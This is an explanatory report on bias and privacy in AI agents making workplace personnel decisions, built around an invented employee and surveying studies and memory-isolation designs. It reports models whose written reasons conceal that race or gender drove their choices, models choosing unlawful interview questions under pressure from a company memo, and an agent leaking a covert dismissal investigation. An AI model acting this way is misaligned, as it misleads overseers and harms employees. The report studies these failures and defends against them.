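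All seven models preferred each of the other versions to the sceptical one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the version that didn't mention AI over the sceptical one about 81% of the time, and GPT-4o did so about 56% of the time, assuming ties were rare. The sceptical candidates, who were not hostile to AI, wanted people to check its output and keep control of decisions, which many employers would consider a strength.

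These were close to forced choices between nearly identical résumés, so they probably exaggerate the effect. Mao and colleagues found the effect was limited when candidates also differed in their qualifications. Still, if Mara had told the company assistant that she didn't trust its answers, she would have reason to keep that remark from an agent drawing up a shortlist.

Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025) tested disability disclosure, which is closer to her situation, in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*. They gave models candidates with the same qualifications, experience and background. The models consistently favoured candidates who said they had no disability, and were less likely to select those who declined to answer. The models' decisions thus showed the problem that arises when other people's openness makes silence suspicious.

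Tests with pregnancy, caring duties or a child's illness seem to be much rarer, although these are the facts an agent is likely to find in a calendar. Some evidence covers career gaps, but it concerns models' opinions rather than their decisions. *BiasLab* (2026) found that ten models all leaned towards the view that candidates with an employment gap perform as well as those without one, but a model could endorse that view and still rank a returning mother lower.

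Most of the other evidence is about gender and race, and it shows that the same personal fact can help someone in one decision and hurt them in another. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models rated women as more qualified than otherwise identical men and were up to three times as likely to hire them. But the models also recommended lower pay for women, in some cases about 89 cents for each dollar paid to a man.

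In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, Rozado (2026) had twenty models choose between a man and a woman. Each pair appeared twice, with the genders swapped. The models chose the woman 56.4% of the time for outcomes people want, such as a promotion or a loan, and 48.7% of the time for outcomes people want to avoid, such as a layoff or an eviction. An employer that has tested its agent on layoffs therefore can't assume that the agent's promotion decisions are fair.

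The direction of the racial gap has also changed between generations of models. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in the candidate's name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, approved candidates with typically White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with typically Black names. A large field experiment with human employers had found a similar gap of 1.6 points. The 13 later models either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names by up to 3.01 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

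This is encouraging because it shows that a model can ignore a personal detail almost completely, at least in a simple test. But developers have faced years of public pressure to deal with race and gender bias, and they probably haven't worked as hard on other personal details, such as hospital visits.

### Whether an agent's reasons reveal the influence

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) gives strong evidence against Mara's employer relying on the agent's explanations instead of this testing. Karvonen and Marks had models decide whether to interview candidates and changed only the signs of race and gender in each résumé. They also told the models not to discriminate.

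In a simple version of the task, these instructions kept the gaps close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then made the task more realistic by adding a company's name, location and description of its culture, or by telling the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black candidates and women. For Mistral Small, an open model, the racial gap rose from 2 points to 11.

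Asking models to reason before answering removed the gap in one of these settings, but the gap returned when hiring became more selective. An employer could easily test its agent on a short, simple prompt, find that personal facts don't affect its decisions, and then cause them to do so by adding a page about company values.

The bias in the models' decisions did not show up in their written reasoning. Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and found no mention of race or gender as a reason. They looked especially closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which had been trained to reason at length. For 63 résumés, its decision changed when only the demographic signals changed, but its reasoning gave neutral-sounding justifications and never mentioned the effect of those signals.

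These models are now old, and reasoning may be a better guide on tasks that a model can only do by working through the steps. A personnel decision probably isn't one of those tasks. A model can nearly always give a respectable reason for preferring one adequate candidate to another, whatever actually decided its choice. Mara might read that Jonas had "more consistent availability" and never learn that the agent had opened her calendar.

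Requiring an explanation doesn't reliably make the decision fairer either. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) had 18 models assess anonymised résumés, with and without first writing two or three sentences of explanation. The gap between the best- and worst-treated groups averaged 7.2 percentage points with explanations and about 6.4 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some models improved and others got worse.

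Filters for offensive language may miss the problem for a similar reason. *Memories That Discriminate*, a study of hiring agents with memory, warns that safeguards may miss a biased reading of a memory when the reading contains no explicit stereotype. "Prefers candidates with stable routines" would pass most filters, even if the agent had drawn that preference from a manager's complaints about parents.

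Explanations still have some use. If an agent writes that it rejected Mara because of her son's illness, the employer has found a problem, though the employer learns very little from an explanation that doesn't mention the illness.

### How hiding a fact can backfire

An employer that finds a personal fact improperly influencing decisions may decide to hide it. But people who can't see a fact about an individual may guess it from the group the person belongs to, which economists call statistical discrimination. Critics of US "ban the box" rules, which keep questions about criminal records off job application forms, argue that an employer who can't ask about a record may assume that applicants from some racial groups are more likely to have one.

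The same thing could happen with caring duties. Suppose an agent takes ten points off the score of any candidate who has them. In this invented company, 40% of the women and 10% of the men have caring duties. If the employer hides who they are, an agent that knows each candidate's gender could apply the average penalty for the group:

| Candidate | Penalty if duties are visible | Penalty if duties are hidden |
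|---|---|---|
| Woman with caring duties | 10 | 4 |
| Woman without caring duties | 0 | 4 |
| Man with caring duties | 10 | 1 |
| Man without caring duties | 0 | 1 |

When the fact is hidden, Mara gains six points and a woman with no caring duties loses four. The average penalty for women is still four points, so hiding the fact only shifts harm from women with caring duties to women without them. If the agent also overestimates how many women have caring duties, women as a group do worse than before.

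Hiding personal facts can also do harm by removing an excuse. In the invented test, hiding Mara's calendar from both decisions would improve her chances of making the shortlist by 18 points but raise her risk of a warning by 45 points. Anonymous job applications can have the same drawback. A recruiter may make allowances for a candidate's short local work history after learning that the candidate moved to the country two years ago, but an anonymous CV leaves that fact out.

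These arguments apply to AI agents with some differences. An agent with access to a mailbox has far more material to guess from than a recruiter with a two-page CV. It may also have learned associations between groups and personal circumstances from its training data, so it can guess without any experience of the company's staff. But an employer can hide both gender and caring duties from an agent, which is hard to do with a manager who works alongside Mara. The employer can also repeat the decision with the gender changed to see whether the agent is guessing.

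Mara's employer could test directly whether the agent is guessing at her hospital visits from her late starts on Tuesdays. It would remove the visits from her calendar, then also spread her six late starts over different days of the week. Suppose the agent leaves her off the shortlist in 40% of runs after the first change and 34% after both. Guessing could then account for up to six percentage points that remained after the visits were hidden. It might account for less, because lateness on Tuesdays could matter for another reason, such as a weekly rush of support calls.

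### What happens when employers hide details from AI

The direct evidence on AI is about job applications, and it shows that models can often infer personal information even after a label such as a name is removed. Tan and colleagues took 100 résumés without names and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of different groups in Singapore, creating 4,000 versions across four ethnicities and two genders. The models could identify ethnicity and gender almost perfectly from these details. Languages were enough to identify ethnicity, while the models inferred gender mainly from activities and hobbies.

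The models also scored the versions differently, although the qualifications were identical. On a scale of 1 to 100, résumés with markers of Chinese and White men tended to score highest, and those with markers of Malay and Indian women lowest. The markers were deliberately stereotypical, so these results are better evidence that such differences can occur than of how often they do.

An employer can't reliably hide a candidate's background from a model by deleting the list of languages. Chen and Xiao tested this with 620 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney, all of which listed English as the only language. Nine models still identified the candidate's background correctly 75.7% of the time from descriptions of interests and community work. Every model was right every time when the clues were obvious, but accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% across models for the faintest clues.

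Yet recognising a candidate's background hardly affected the scores. Chen and Xiao estimated that any common effect of ethnicity was smaller than 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. An agent may therefore be able to work out a fact and still make almost no use of it, which should be weighed against Tan and colleagues' results.

The two studies differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. Tan and colleagues tested more models, including commercial ones, and counted how often each group reached the top score for a job, so very small differences could affect the result. Chen and Xiao's candidates met every essential requirement, and most models shortlisted all of them, which left little room for any group to do worse. The competitive case matters more for Mara because, when several good candidates compete for one place, a fraction of a point can decide who gets it.

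Other experiments suggest that removing an explicit label helps somewhat. When Rozado deleted the gender field but left the names, women's share of desirable outcomes fell from 56.4% to 54.1%. Deleting the ethnicity field eliminated a very small difference between ethnic groups.

Gharat and colleagues went further and removed explicit signs of gender from both the recruiters' memories and the candidates' biographies. Before the change, men's share of the attention was 68% when the recruiter's memory favoured men and 30% when it favoured women. Afterwards, the shares were 56% and 40%, so the gap fell from 38 points to 16. Words such as "actress" and "husband" still revealed some candidates' gender.

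This suggests that hiding the calendar from a workplace agent is worthwhile for the shortlist, but that the employer should measure any effect that remains. How the employer hides the fact also matters. In Kamruzzaman and Kim's study, candidates who declined to answer a question about disability did worse than those who reported no disability, so a field marked "not disclosed" may itself do harm. Removing the question for everyone would be safer.

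### Hiding a fact inside the model

Karvonen and Marks tried a different approach, which lets the model read the whole résumé but stops it from using race or gender. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, as it works. The researchers compared the average activations for texts about Black and White people, and for texts about men and women, to find the direction in which each pair differed. They then adjusted the activations while the model was reading a résumé:

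v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the original activation, u is a vector of length one in the direction associated with race, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. The term v·u measures how far the activation lies along that direction. After the adjustment, every candidate has the same value, b, along that direction, whatever their race. A second adjustment does the same for gender.

In the four open models the researchers tested, this usually reduced the gaps to under one percentage point and always to under 2.5. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, even though they had found the direction using other texts. It lowered scores on a general knowledge test by less than half a point for two of the models and by 3.7 points at most.

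An employer could in principle apply such an adjustment to the shortlist and switch it off for the warning, where the hospital visits should count. But someone would first have to find a direction for family illness, which may be less distinct than race or gender. The employer would also need access to the model's internal calculations, which companies that rent a commercial model don't normally have.

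### Agents that ask for what they can't see

If an employer hides a fact from an agent, the agent may still ask for it. *HireWatch* (Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt, 2026) tested how often models choose interview questions that US federal employment law does not allow. Each of 18 models had to pick 25 questions from a list of 200, of which 50 were unlawful, including questions about pregnancy, past sick days and childcare arrangements. Nine US lawyers checked the classification.

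When the models had only a description of the job, unlawful questions made up at most 6.6% of any model's choices. The researchers then added different versions of a company memo. In one version, an internal policy made certain personal areas a compulsory part of the assessment. In another, the company's insurer demanded candidates without pre-existing conditions. With the policy memo, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of unlawful choices rose from zero to 63.4%, though the researchers had switched off its reasoning. With the insurance memo, the rate was 41.7% for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.6% for the newer GPT-5.4. None of the memos changed Claude Opus 4.7's choices much.

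People gave way to pressure too. About 40 HR professionals did the same task, and 1.2% of the questions they chose were unlawful. In a group that also saw the policy memo, the rate was 11.6%, and half of the models had a higher rate than that. Instructions that named the relevant laws lowered the rate to 1.9% for the HR professionals and greatly reduced violations for most of the models, but did not eliminate them.

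The study didn't test what the models would do with a candidate's answers. But some of the unlawful questions that models chose most often sounded practical, such as whether the candidate needed an accommodation or who would look after the children. An agent that can't open Mara's calendar might ask her a similar question before recommending her for team lead, and she would find it hard not to answer.

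## Memory and context-sharing designs that limit what an agent uses

Telling an agent to protect people's privacy is the simplest way to limit it, but this has little effect. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) tested such an instruction on three models, giving it before sequences of tasks involving email, calendars and notes. The share of tasks without a leak stayed at about 88% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, rose from 68.1% to 70.7% for Kimi K2 and fell from 89.5% to 86.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. An employer that wants to enforce a rule about personal context probably has to build it into the software around the model.

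Researchers have proposed several ways to limit what an agent uses, mostly for personal assistants that protect their users' secrets from outsiders. In a personnel decision, however, the user is usually a manager or an HR officer, and the secrets belong to Mara.

### Separate memories for separate roles

Johnson, Kumankumah and colleagues (2026), in *AIM*, describe a memory system from Microsoft that many users and agents share. It handles each message in four steps:

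1. A model decides whether the message calls for storing, changing, deleting or looking up a memory.
2. If there is something to store, the model extracts the facts.
3. It labels each fact private, so that only that user can retrieve it, or public, so that everyone can.
4. When someone makes a request, the database searches only the public facts and that person's own private ones.

The last step is an ordinary database rule, so clever wording can't get around it, but the labels it relies on can be wrong. On 672 invented interactions involving 93 users, GPT-5.4 chose the right label 96.0% of the time and Llama 3.3 89.5%. Some errors would only hide a harmless fact, but a "public" label on Mara's burnout would open it to the whole company. The test also covered coding, customer support, education and travel, where private facts may be easier to recognise than in HR.

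Two labels are too few for Mara's case. Her manager needs the hospital dates to plan shifts but shouldn't use them for the shortlist, and her colleagues don't need them. Johnson and colleagues suggest limiting some public memories to particular groups of users. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) proposes role-based permissions, so that a project manager's agent could read summaries of a developer's work without seeing the code changes.

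Giving the shift-planning agent and the promotion agent separate memories serves contextual integrity, but it also keeps useful information from passing between them. If the promotion agent has no record that HR excused four of Mara's six late starts, it may count all six against her. Someone still has to decide which conclusions one agent may send to another.

### Permission checks before retrieval

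Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, bases permission on who was present when the agent learned a fact. The system stores each fact with its audience, the people in the original conversation. Before it builds the text for the model, it identifies everyone in the current conversation. It then admits a fact only if all of them belonged to the original audience:

V ⊆ A

Here V is the set of people in the current conversation and A is the fact's audience. If the system can't tell who is present, it admits only public facts.

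Suppose Mara and her manager discussed the hospital dates in a chat with the manager's agent. If the manager later discusses the shortlist in a chat that includes the head of support, the agent can't use the dates, because the head of support wasn't in the first conversation. But if the manager asks for a shortlist in a private chat with the agent, the rule allows the agent to use the dates. The rule controls who receives a fact but not what they use it for, so it enforces only part of contextual integrity. An employer could fix this by treating "manager planning shifts" and "manager choosing a team lead" as two different people.

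In 79 invented scenarios, the system never included a forbidden fact in the text for the model, and it fell back to public facts in all 16 uncertain cases. Liu acknowledges that this result follows from the rule itself. It shows that the software applied the rule correctly in these scenarios, but not that the rule forbids the right facts.

Liu's system also withholds some facts unnecessarily. If Mara tells two colleagues about her son in separate chats, the agent can't mention him when both are present. A summary that combines several conversations has no single audience, so the system withholds it from everyone except the agent's owner, who can see everything. That makes sense for a personal assistant, but if the HR department owns the agent, the rule gives Mara no protection from HR.

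### A separate component that chooses the facts

*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024), an early design of this kind from researchers at Google, divides the work between two models. The first, the minimiser, reads the user's task description and whole profile, and selects the facts the task needs. The second sees only those facts and talks to the outside party. The minimiser makes its selection before the conversation starts, so the outside party can't influence it. If the outside party needs something else, the agent must ask the user.

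The researchers tested this with messages that invented an emergency, such as an alien invasion, to justify a request for private data. An ordinary Gemini Ultra agent protected 45% of the private information, while a version with a minimiser protected 97%. In normal conversations, however, the version with the minimiser correctly answered 88.7% of the appropriate questions, compared with 98.9% for the ordinary agent.

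This design serves the task-limited position and has the same weakness: it depends on how someone describes the task. When the minimiser received only a general area, such as health or scheduling, average protection fell from 96.8% to 68.6%. An employer that describes the task as "HR matters" could see a similar drop. A model can also generate a reason to include almost anything. The model that labelled the test data marked holiday preferences as appropriate for a job interview, on the grounds that an employer might need certainty when scheduling shifts.

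Privacy Conductor (Thornton et al.) takes the decision about who may receive a document away from the model. A person or body with authority labels each document in advance with its sensitivity level and the roles that may receive it. When a request arrives, a fixed program checks the requester's role and, for personal documents, whether the requester has an approved relationship with the person concerned. The program refuses the request unless every check succeeds. It never reads the wording of the request, so a manager can't obtain Mara's medical certificate by describing the matter as urgent.

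In the fictional clinic described earlier, the program followed its policy without error. As a shortcut, Thornton and colleagues then had models write the labels, using seven set-ups. Depending on the set-up, the program wrongly released documents in 9 to 64 of the 2,520 cases and wrongly refused them in 26 to 100. Labels from GPT-5.4 led to the fewest wrongful releases but the most wrongful refusals.

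One person wrote the reference labels, so some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements. But the models were also inconsistent. When each labelled the same documents five times, between 13 and 124 access decisions changed. Taking a majority vote didn't reliably help. An HR department that used a model to write its policy would get a somewhat different policy each time.

Privacy Conductor can implement any of the four positions, depending on who writes the labels. If a works council has to approve the labels, the program enforces an agreement with the staff. Its main practical limit is that each label covers a whole document. If Mara's certificate contains both dates and a diagnosis, HR would have to store them separately to release one without the other.

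PrivacyFlow starts from the opposite assumption, that no set of rules written in advance can cover every situation. Before the agent acts, a planning model works through these steps:

1. It rates the sensitivity of the information that the request involves.
2. It drafts a plan and records where each piece of information came from and why someone collected it.
3. It estimates what each recipient could infer by combining the new information with what they already know.
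4. It checks whether each transfer fits the norms of the original setting.
5. It approves the plan, revises it, blocks it or asks the user.

Staab and colleagues tested PrivacyFlow on 986 sequences of about six tasks each. With PrivacyFlow, the share of sequences without any leak rose from 52.9% to 75.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 14.6% to 69.8% for DeepSeek V3.2. Usefulness, scored from 0 to 1, fell from 0.970 to 0.942 for Gemini and from 0.902 to 0.716 for DeepSeek. Each sequence took almost four times as long with Gemini. Even the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, leaked in about 18% of sequences, partly because nothing forces the model that carries out the plan to follow it.

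PrivacyFlow serves contextual integrity, and its questions to the user could also support worker control. But in an HR department, the agent would be asking Mara's manager for permission to use Mara's secrets, and it would have to ask Mara instead to give her that control. The number of questions could also be a problem. GPT-5.4 consulted the simulated user on 89.4% of its tasks, and people who face that many requests may well start approving them without reading them.

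Fixed rules seem better for personnel decisions because an HR department makes a limited range of decisions and can write a policy for each kind, whereas a personal assistant may face thousands of kinds of request. PrivacyFlow is better suited to drafting messages, where no list of rules could cover every recipient.

### Memory filters

Zhang and colleagues, whose tests showed that unrelated memories can affect agents' work, also built a filter called MemGate. This small neural network compares the request with each memory the agent's normal search finds. It plays down the features that make a memory look relevant for the wrong reasons, then reranks the memories. Only the highest-ranked ones reach the model. The researchers trained MemGate on 1,640 pairs, each with one suitable and one unsuitable memory.

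In the personal agent OpenClaw running GPT-4o-mini, the MemGate filter reduced the share of answers improperly influenced by an unrelated part of the user's life from 27.0% to 3.5%. It added about an eighth of a second to a typical search, and the agent also became better at using helpful memories. MemGate helped less with tool settings that should have depended only on the task, where the failure rate fell from 62.9% to 54.3%, compared with 48.6% when the agent had no memory.

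Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, gave the model every memory but sorted them under headings such as health, employment and schedule. When the model that sorted the memories could add its own headings, leakage between areas of life fell by an average of 8.8 percentage points across seven models.

These improvements may not carry over to other agents. *MemAdapter* (Ning, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and five memory systems. MemGate reduced leakage between areas of life in only one system, by 4.5 points, and increased it in three. Sorting under headings increased it slightly in all five. Ning and colleagues were promoting a rival method and used a different model, so their results don't refute the earlier ones. But an employer would need to test a filter on its own agent before relying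 on it.

The paper's own method, MemAdapter, gives the model the memories but tries to limit their influence. The model first generates several hypothetical tasks in which a memory might come up and works out what the memory could properly support in each. It then writes an instruction for the actual task and checks its answer against that instruction. For example, if a user is a cardiologist, the agent may use technical language but shouldn't recommend a treatment just because the user prefers it. In Mara's case, the instruction would let the agent use her hospital visits to excuse her lateness but not to lower her ranking.

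This design comes closest to the position that an agent should consider the employee's whole situation, because the agent sees everything and tries to use each fact fairly. Across the five memory systems, MemAdapter reduced the rate at which the model deferred to a user's remembered beliefs by 21 to 31 points. But about three in ten answers still failed the test for leakage between areas of life. That is too many for a shortlist, because Mara could lose a promotion over a single failure.

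Filters check for memories that don't suit the request, but Mara's hospital visits may look suitable for both decisions. A filter would need the employer's policy to identify the only decision in which the visits are allowed to count.

### Passing on a restriction without its reason

The recipient of an agent's message often needs to know what to do but not why. Just as the ADA requires employers to keep medical information in a separate file, an agent can tell Mara's manager her new start time on Tuesdays without giving the reason.

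PrivacyFlow includes a version of this. It first tries to leave a sensitive detail out, then to make it more general, then to mask it, and finally to get consent. If even the general version would reveal too much, it leaves the detail out. Choosing the right level of detail is difficult. Staab and colleagues examined 200 tasks in which PrivacyFlow had leaked information, and in half of them the planning model had included more than the recipient needed. In one, it gave an exact street address to someone who only had to confirm a postcode.

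Agents without such a design can fail badly. In a pilot study by the same researchers, an OpenClaw agent scheduling a dismissal meeting revealed to the employee a covert investigation and a plan to revoke their access.

For routine cases, an employer can avoid relying on the agent's judgment by giving it a form instead of a blank message. The form for a change of hours might have fields for the day, start time and end date but none for a reason, and ordinary software can enforce this. The drawback is that Mara's manager can't respond sensibly to changes without knowing the reason. If the hospital moves an appointment to Thursday, Mara has to go back to HR or explain the matter herself. This design mainly serves contextual integrity, but it also gives Mara some control because she can choose to tell her manager more.

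### Memory controls in current products

Current products mostly separate memories by user. According to *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), ChatGPT and Claude tie memories to a user's account, and other accounts can't retrieve them. ChatGPT's workspaces for organisations also separate each organisation's data from that of others and let administrators set how long to keep it. Mem0, a memory component that developers build into their own agents, can also separate memories by agent, session and application, although it keeps them all in the same physical store.

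Separating memories by account stops Jonas's assistant from reading Mara's, but her manager's assistant can still store information about the hospital while planning shifts and retrieve it when drafting the shortlist, because both tasks use the same account. Mem0's labels could keep the two tasks' memories separate if the employer set up a different agent for each task.

Copilot's controls don't let administrators choose which kinds of information it remembers, so an employer that wants to separate memories by purpose would probably have to build separate agents.

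### Mara's two decisions in one pipeline

An employer could combine several of these designs. For example, HR and the works council could write the access policy, and a fixed program could enforce it. A discipline agent and a promotion agent could have separate memories. A third agent, the leave checker, could open the leave file, and also the shift notes if the employee agrees, but could answer only with a number.

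| Stage | Warning | Shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | Attendance in the HR record, the certificate in the leave file and the hospital dates in the shift system | Work results and colleagues' feedback forms in a promotion file |
| Retrieved | The discipline agent gets the six dates and the lateness rule; the leave checker opens the certificate and, if Mara agrees, the shift notes | The promotion agent gets every candidate's results, feedback and number of unexcused late starts |
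| Turned into a restriction | "Four of six late starts excused" | "Two unexcused late starts", with no dates or reasons |
| Referred to a human | An HR officer with no role in the promotion decides | A panel decides, and asks every candidate about early starts if the job requires them |
| Logged | Each file that an agent opened, the purpose and the answer it passed on | The exact text that the promotion agent received |

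The burnout chats stay in Mara's own assistant account, and the employer doesn't collect her post about union organising.

Suppose the company's rule calls for a warning after three unexcused late starts in a quarter. The certificate covers two of Mara's six, so the leave checker first reports two as excused. That leaves four unexcused, enough for a warning. Before the discipline agent makes a recommendation, the employer invites Mara to explain, as it does for everyone in this position. She lets the leave checker compare the remaining dates with the shift notes, and it finds hospital visits on two more. With only two unexcused late starts, the discipline agent recommends no warning.

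The promotion agent then receives the number two for Mara and the equivalent number for every other candidate. It isn't told that she had six late starts or that someone excused four of them, so it has less basis for inferring anything about her health or family.

This arrangement draws on each position. Each agent's narrow access comes from the task-limited view, and the search for an excuse comes from the view that the employer should consider the whole situation. The separate memories protect the terms on which Mara shared the hospital dates. Worker control gives her a say over the shift notes and the works council a say over the policy.

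The pipeline can still fail her. If she ignores the invitation, the agent will recommend a warning, and she'll have to hope that the HR officer talks to her before deciding. The leave checker could also misread a date. And if the manager who plans her shifts sits on the promotion panel, he already knows about the hospital, so the employer would have to replace him on the panel.

### Repeating a decision without a personal fact

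An employer can check the pipeline by running Mara's case with and without a personal fact. Liu's design makes the first part of this audit quick because the system saves the exact text it prepares for each request to the model. The auditor replaces the hospital visits with ordinary meetings, rebuilds the text for the promotion agent and compares the two versions. If they are identical, the stored record of the visits can't have affected the ranking. This one comparison replaces hundreds of runs, provided the auditor checks everything the agent retrieves along the way.

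In Mara's case, the texts would differ only in her number of unexcused late starts, which would be two with the hospital visits taken into account and four without them. The auditor would have the agent rank the candidates many times with each version to measure the influence of that change. Taking the visits into account should help Mara or make no difference. If the agent ranks her lower when it does so, something is wrong.

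For the warning, the auditor should check that the agent does take the visits into account, because they are a good excuse. Removing them should make a warning more likely. If it makes no difference, the agent is ignoring them.

If a forbidden document gets through, a method from Thornton and colleagues can find the cause. They corrected one field of a document's label at a time and reran the access check. This shows exactly which field was responsible, because the check always gives the same answer to the same input. A language model's answers vary, so the same method can only estimate why the model ranked someone lower.

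Facts that belong in the file also need testing, because they can make an agent's answers less accurate. Ning and colleagues chose test questions for which every retrieved memory was accurate and relevant, and found that adding those memories reduced accuracy from 96.0% to 77.3%. The questions came from tests designed to catch models that rely too much on memories, so the drop may be smaller in ordinary work. But an accurate attendance record could still mislead an agent about whether Mara would make a good team lead.

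The auditor has to see the hospital visits to remove them, so the employer should choose someone who has no part in either decision.

### Whether separation hides a need for accommodation

Critics of strict separation can argue that it stops anyone from noticing when an employee needs help. Mara's late starts, her certificate and her remarks about exhaustion might together suggest depression, but no agent in the pipeline has access to all three. She may not realise that she could ask for different hours.

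Some evidence suggests that strict limits make agents miss helpful context. Hannoon and colleagues tested a filter that admitted only memories very similar to the user's request. Leakage between areas of life fell from 56.2% to 24.4%, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 23.3% to 71.3%. The test used conversations with a personal assistant, and a similarity threshold is a crude filter. Still, an employer that blocks everything except obvious matches will probably miss many employees who need help.

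Wide access doesn't guarantee that an agent will notice relevant facts, either. In *EvoMemState*, Xiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested five memory systems on questions that required several linked facts, such as an old preference and a later change to it. Three of them missed at least one relevant fact in 58% to 62% of cases. Telling the model to reconsider its memories before answering didn't help, even when it had all the facts it needed. An agent with access to all of Mara's records might find her hospital visits but miss the later message moving them to the afternoon.

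A better answer is to offer help where the employee has already asked for it. When Mara tells the company assistant that she is exhausted, it could explain how to request different hours and offer to draft the request. HR would learn nothing unless she sent it. The invitation to explain her late starts could also include a question about whether a change to her work would help. Some employees will ignore both offers, and the objection still holds for them. The employer could let the leave checker alert an occupational health adviser after repeated absences, if staff know this in advance and the adviser can't pass the reason on to HR.

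It's less clear whether deliberately keeping the assistant's chats from HR would satisfy the law. In the UK, the duty to accommodate can cover a disability that the employer should have known about, so not having seen the chats may not be a defence.

### Whether ordinary records reveal private facts anyway

The other objection is that an agent can infer facts the employer has hidden from it. In tests of AirGapAgent, for example, an email address could reveal someone's name or gender even after the minimiser had removed both.

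PrivacyFlow tries to anticipate such inferences by estimating what a recipient could deduce. In one case from the pilot study, the phrases "procedure deviations" and "remediation actions" in a meeting agenda were enough for a manager to learn of a confidential audit of their own work. A check on what the recipient already knew might have caught this. Such a check doesn't catch everything. Of the 200 failures that Staab and colleagues examined, 23 involved inferences or information crossing into the wrong setting. In one of them, PrivacyFlow used the vague phrase "medical hardship" in a message to a hospital that was owed money and could look up the person's treatment.

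The check also needs a profile of what each recipient knows. To predict what Mara's manager might guess about her son, the system has to hold information about both of them, which creates another store of sensitive data.

Giving the agent less detailed records is safer. The promotion agent in the pipeline receives a count of unexcused late starts, so it can't notice that they fall on Tuesdays. But Mara's work results could reveal the same pattern if they list when she answered each support request. The employer could provide quarterly totals instead, but the agent would then lose some evidence that matters for a team lead, such as how well Mara copes on the busiest days.
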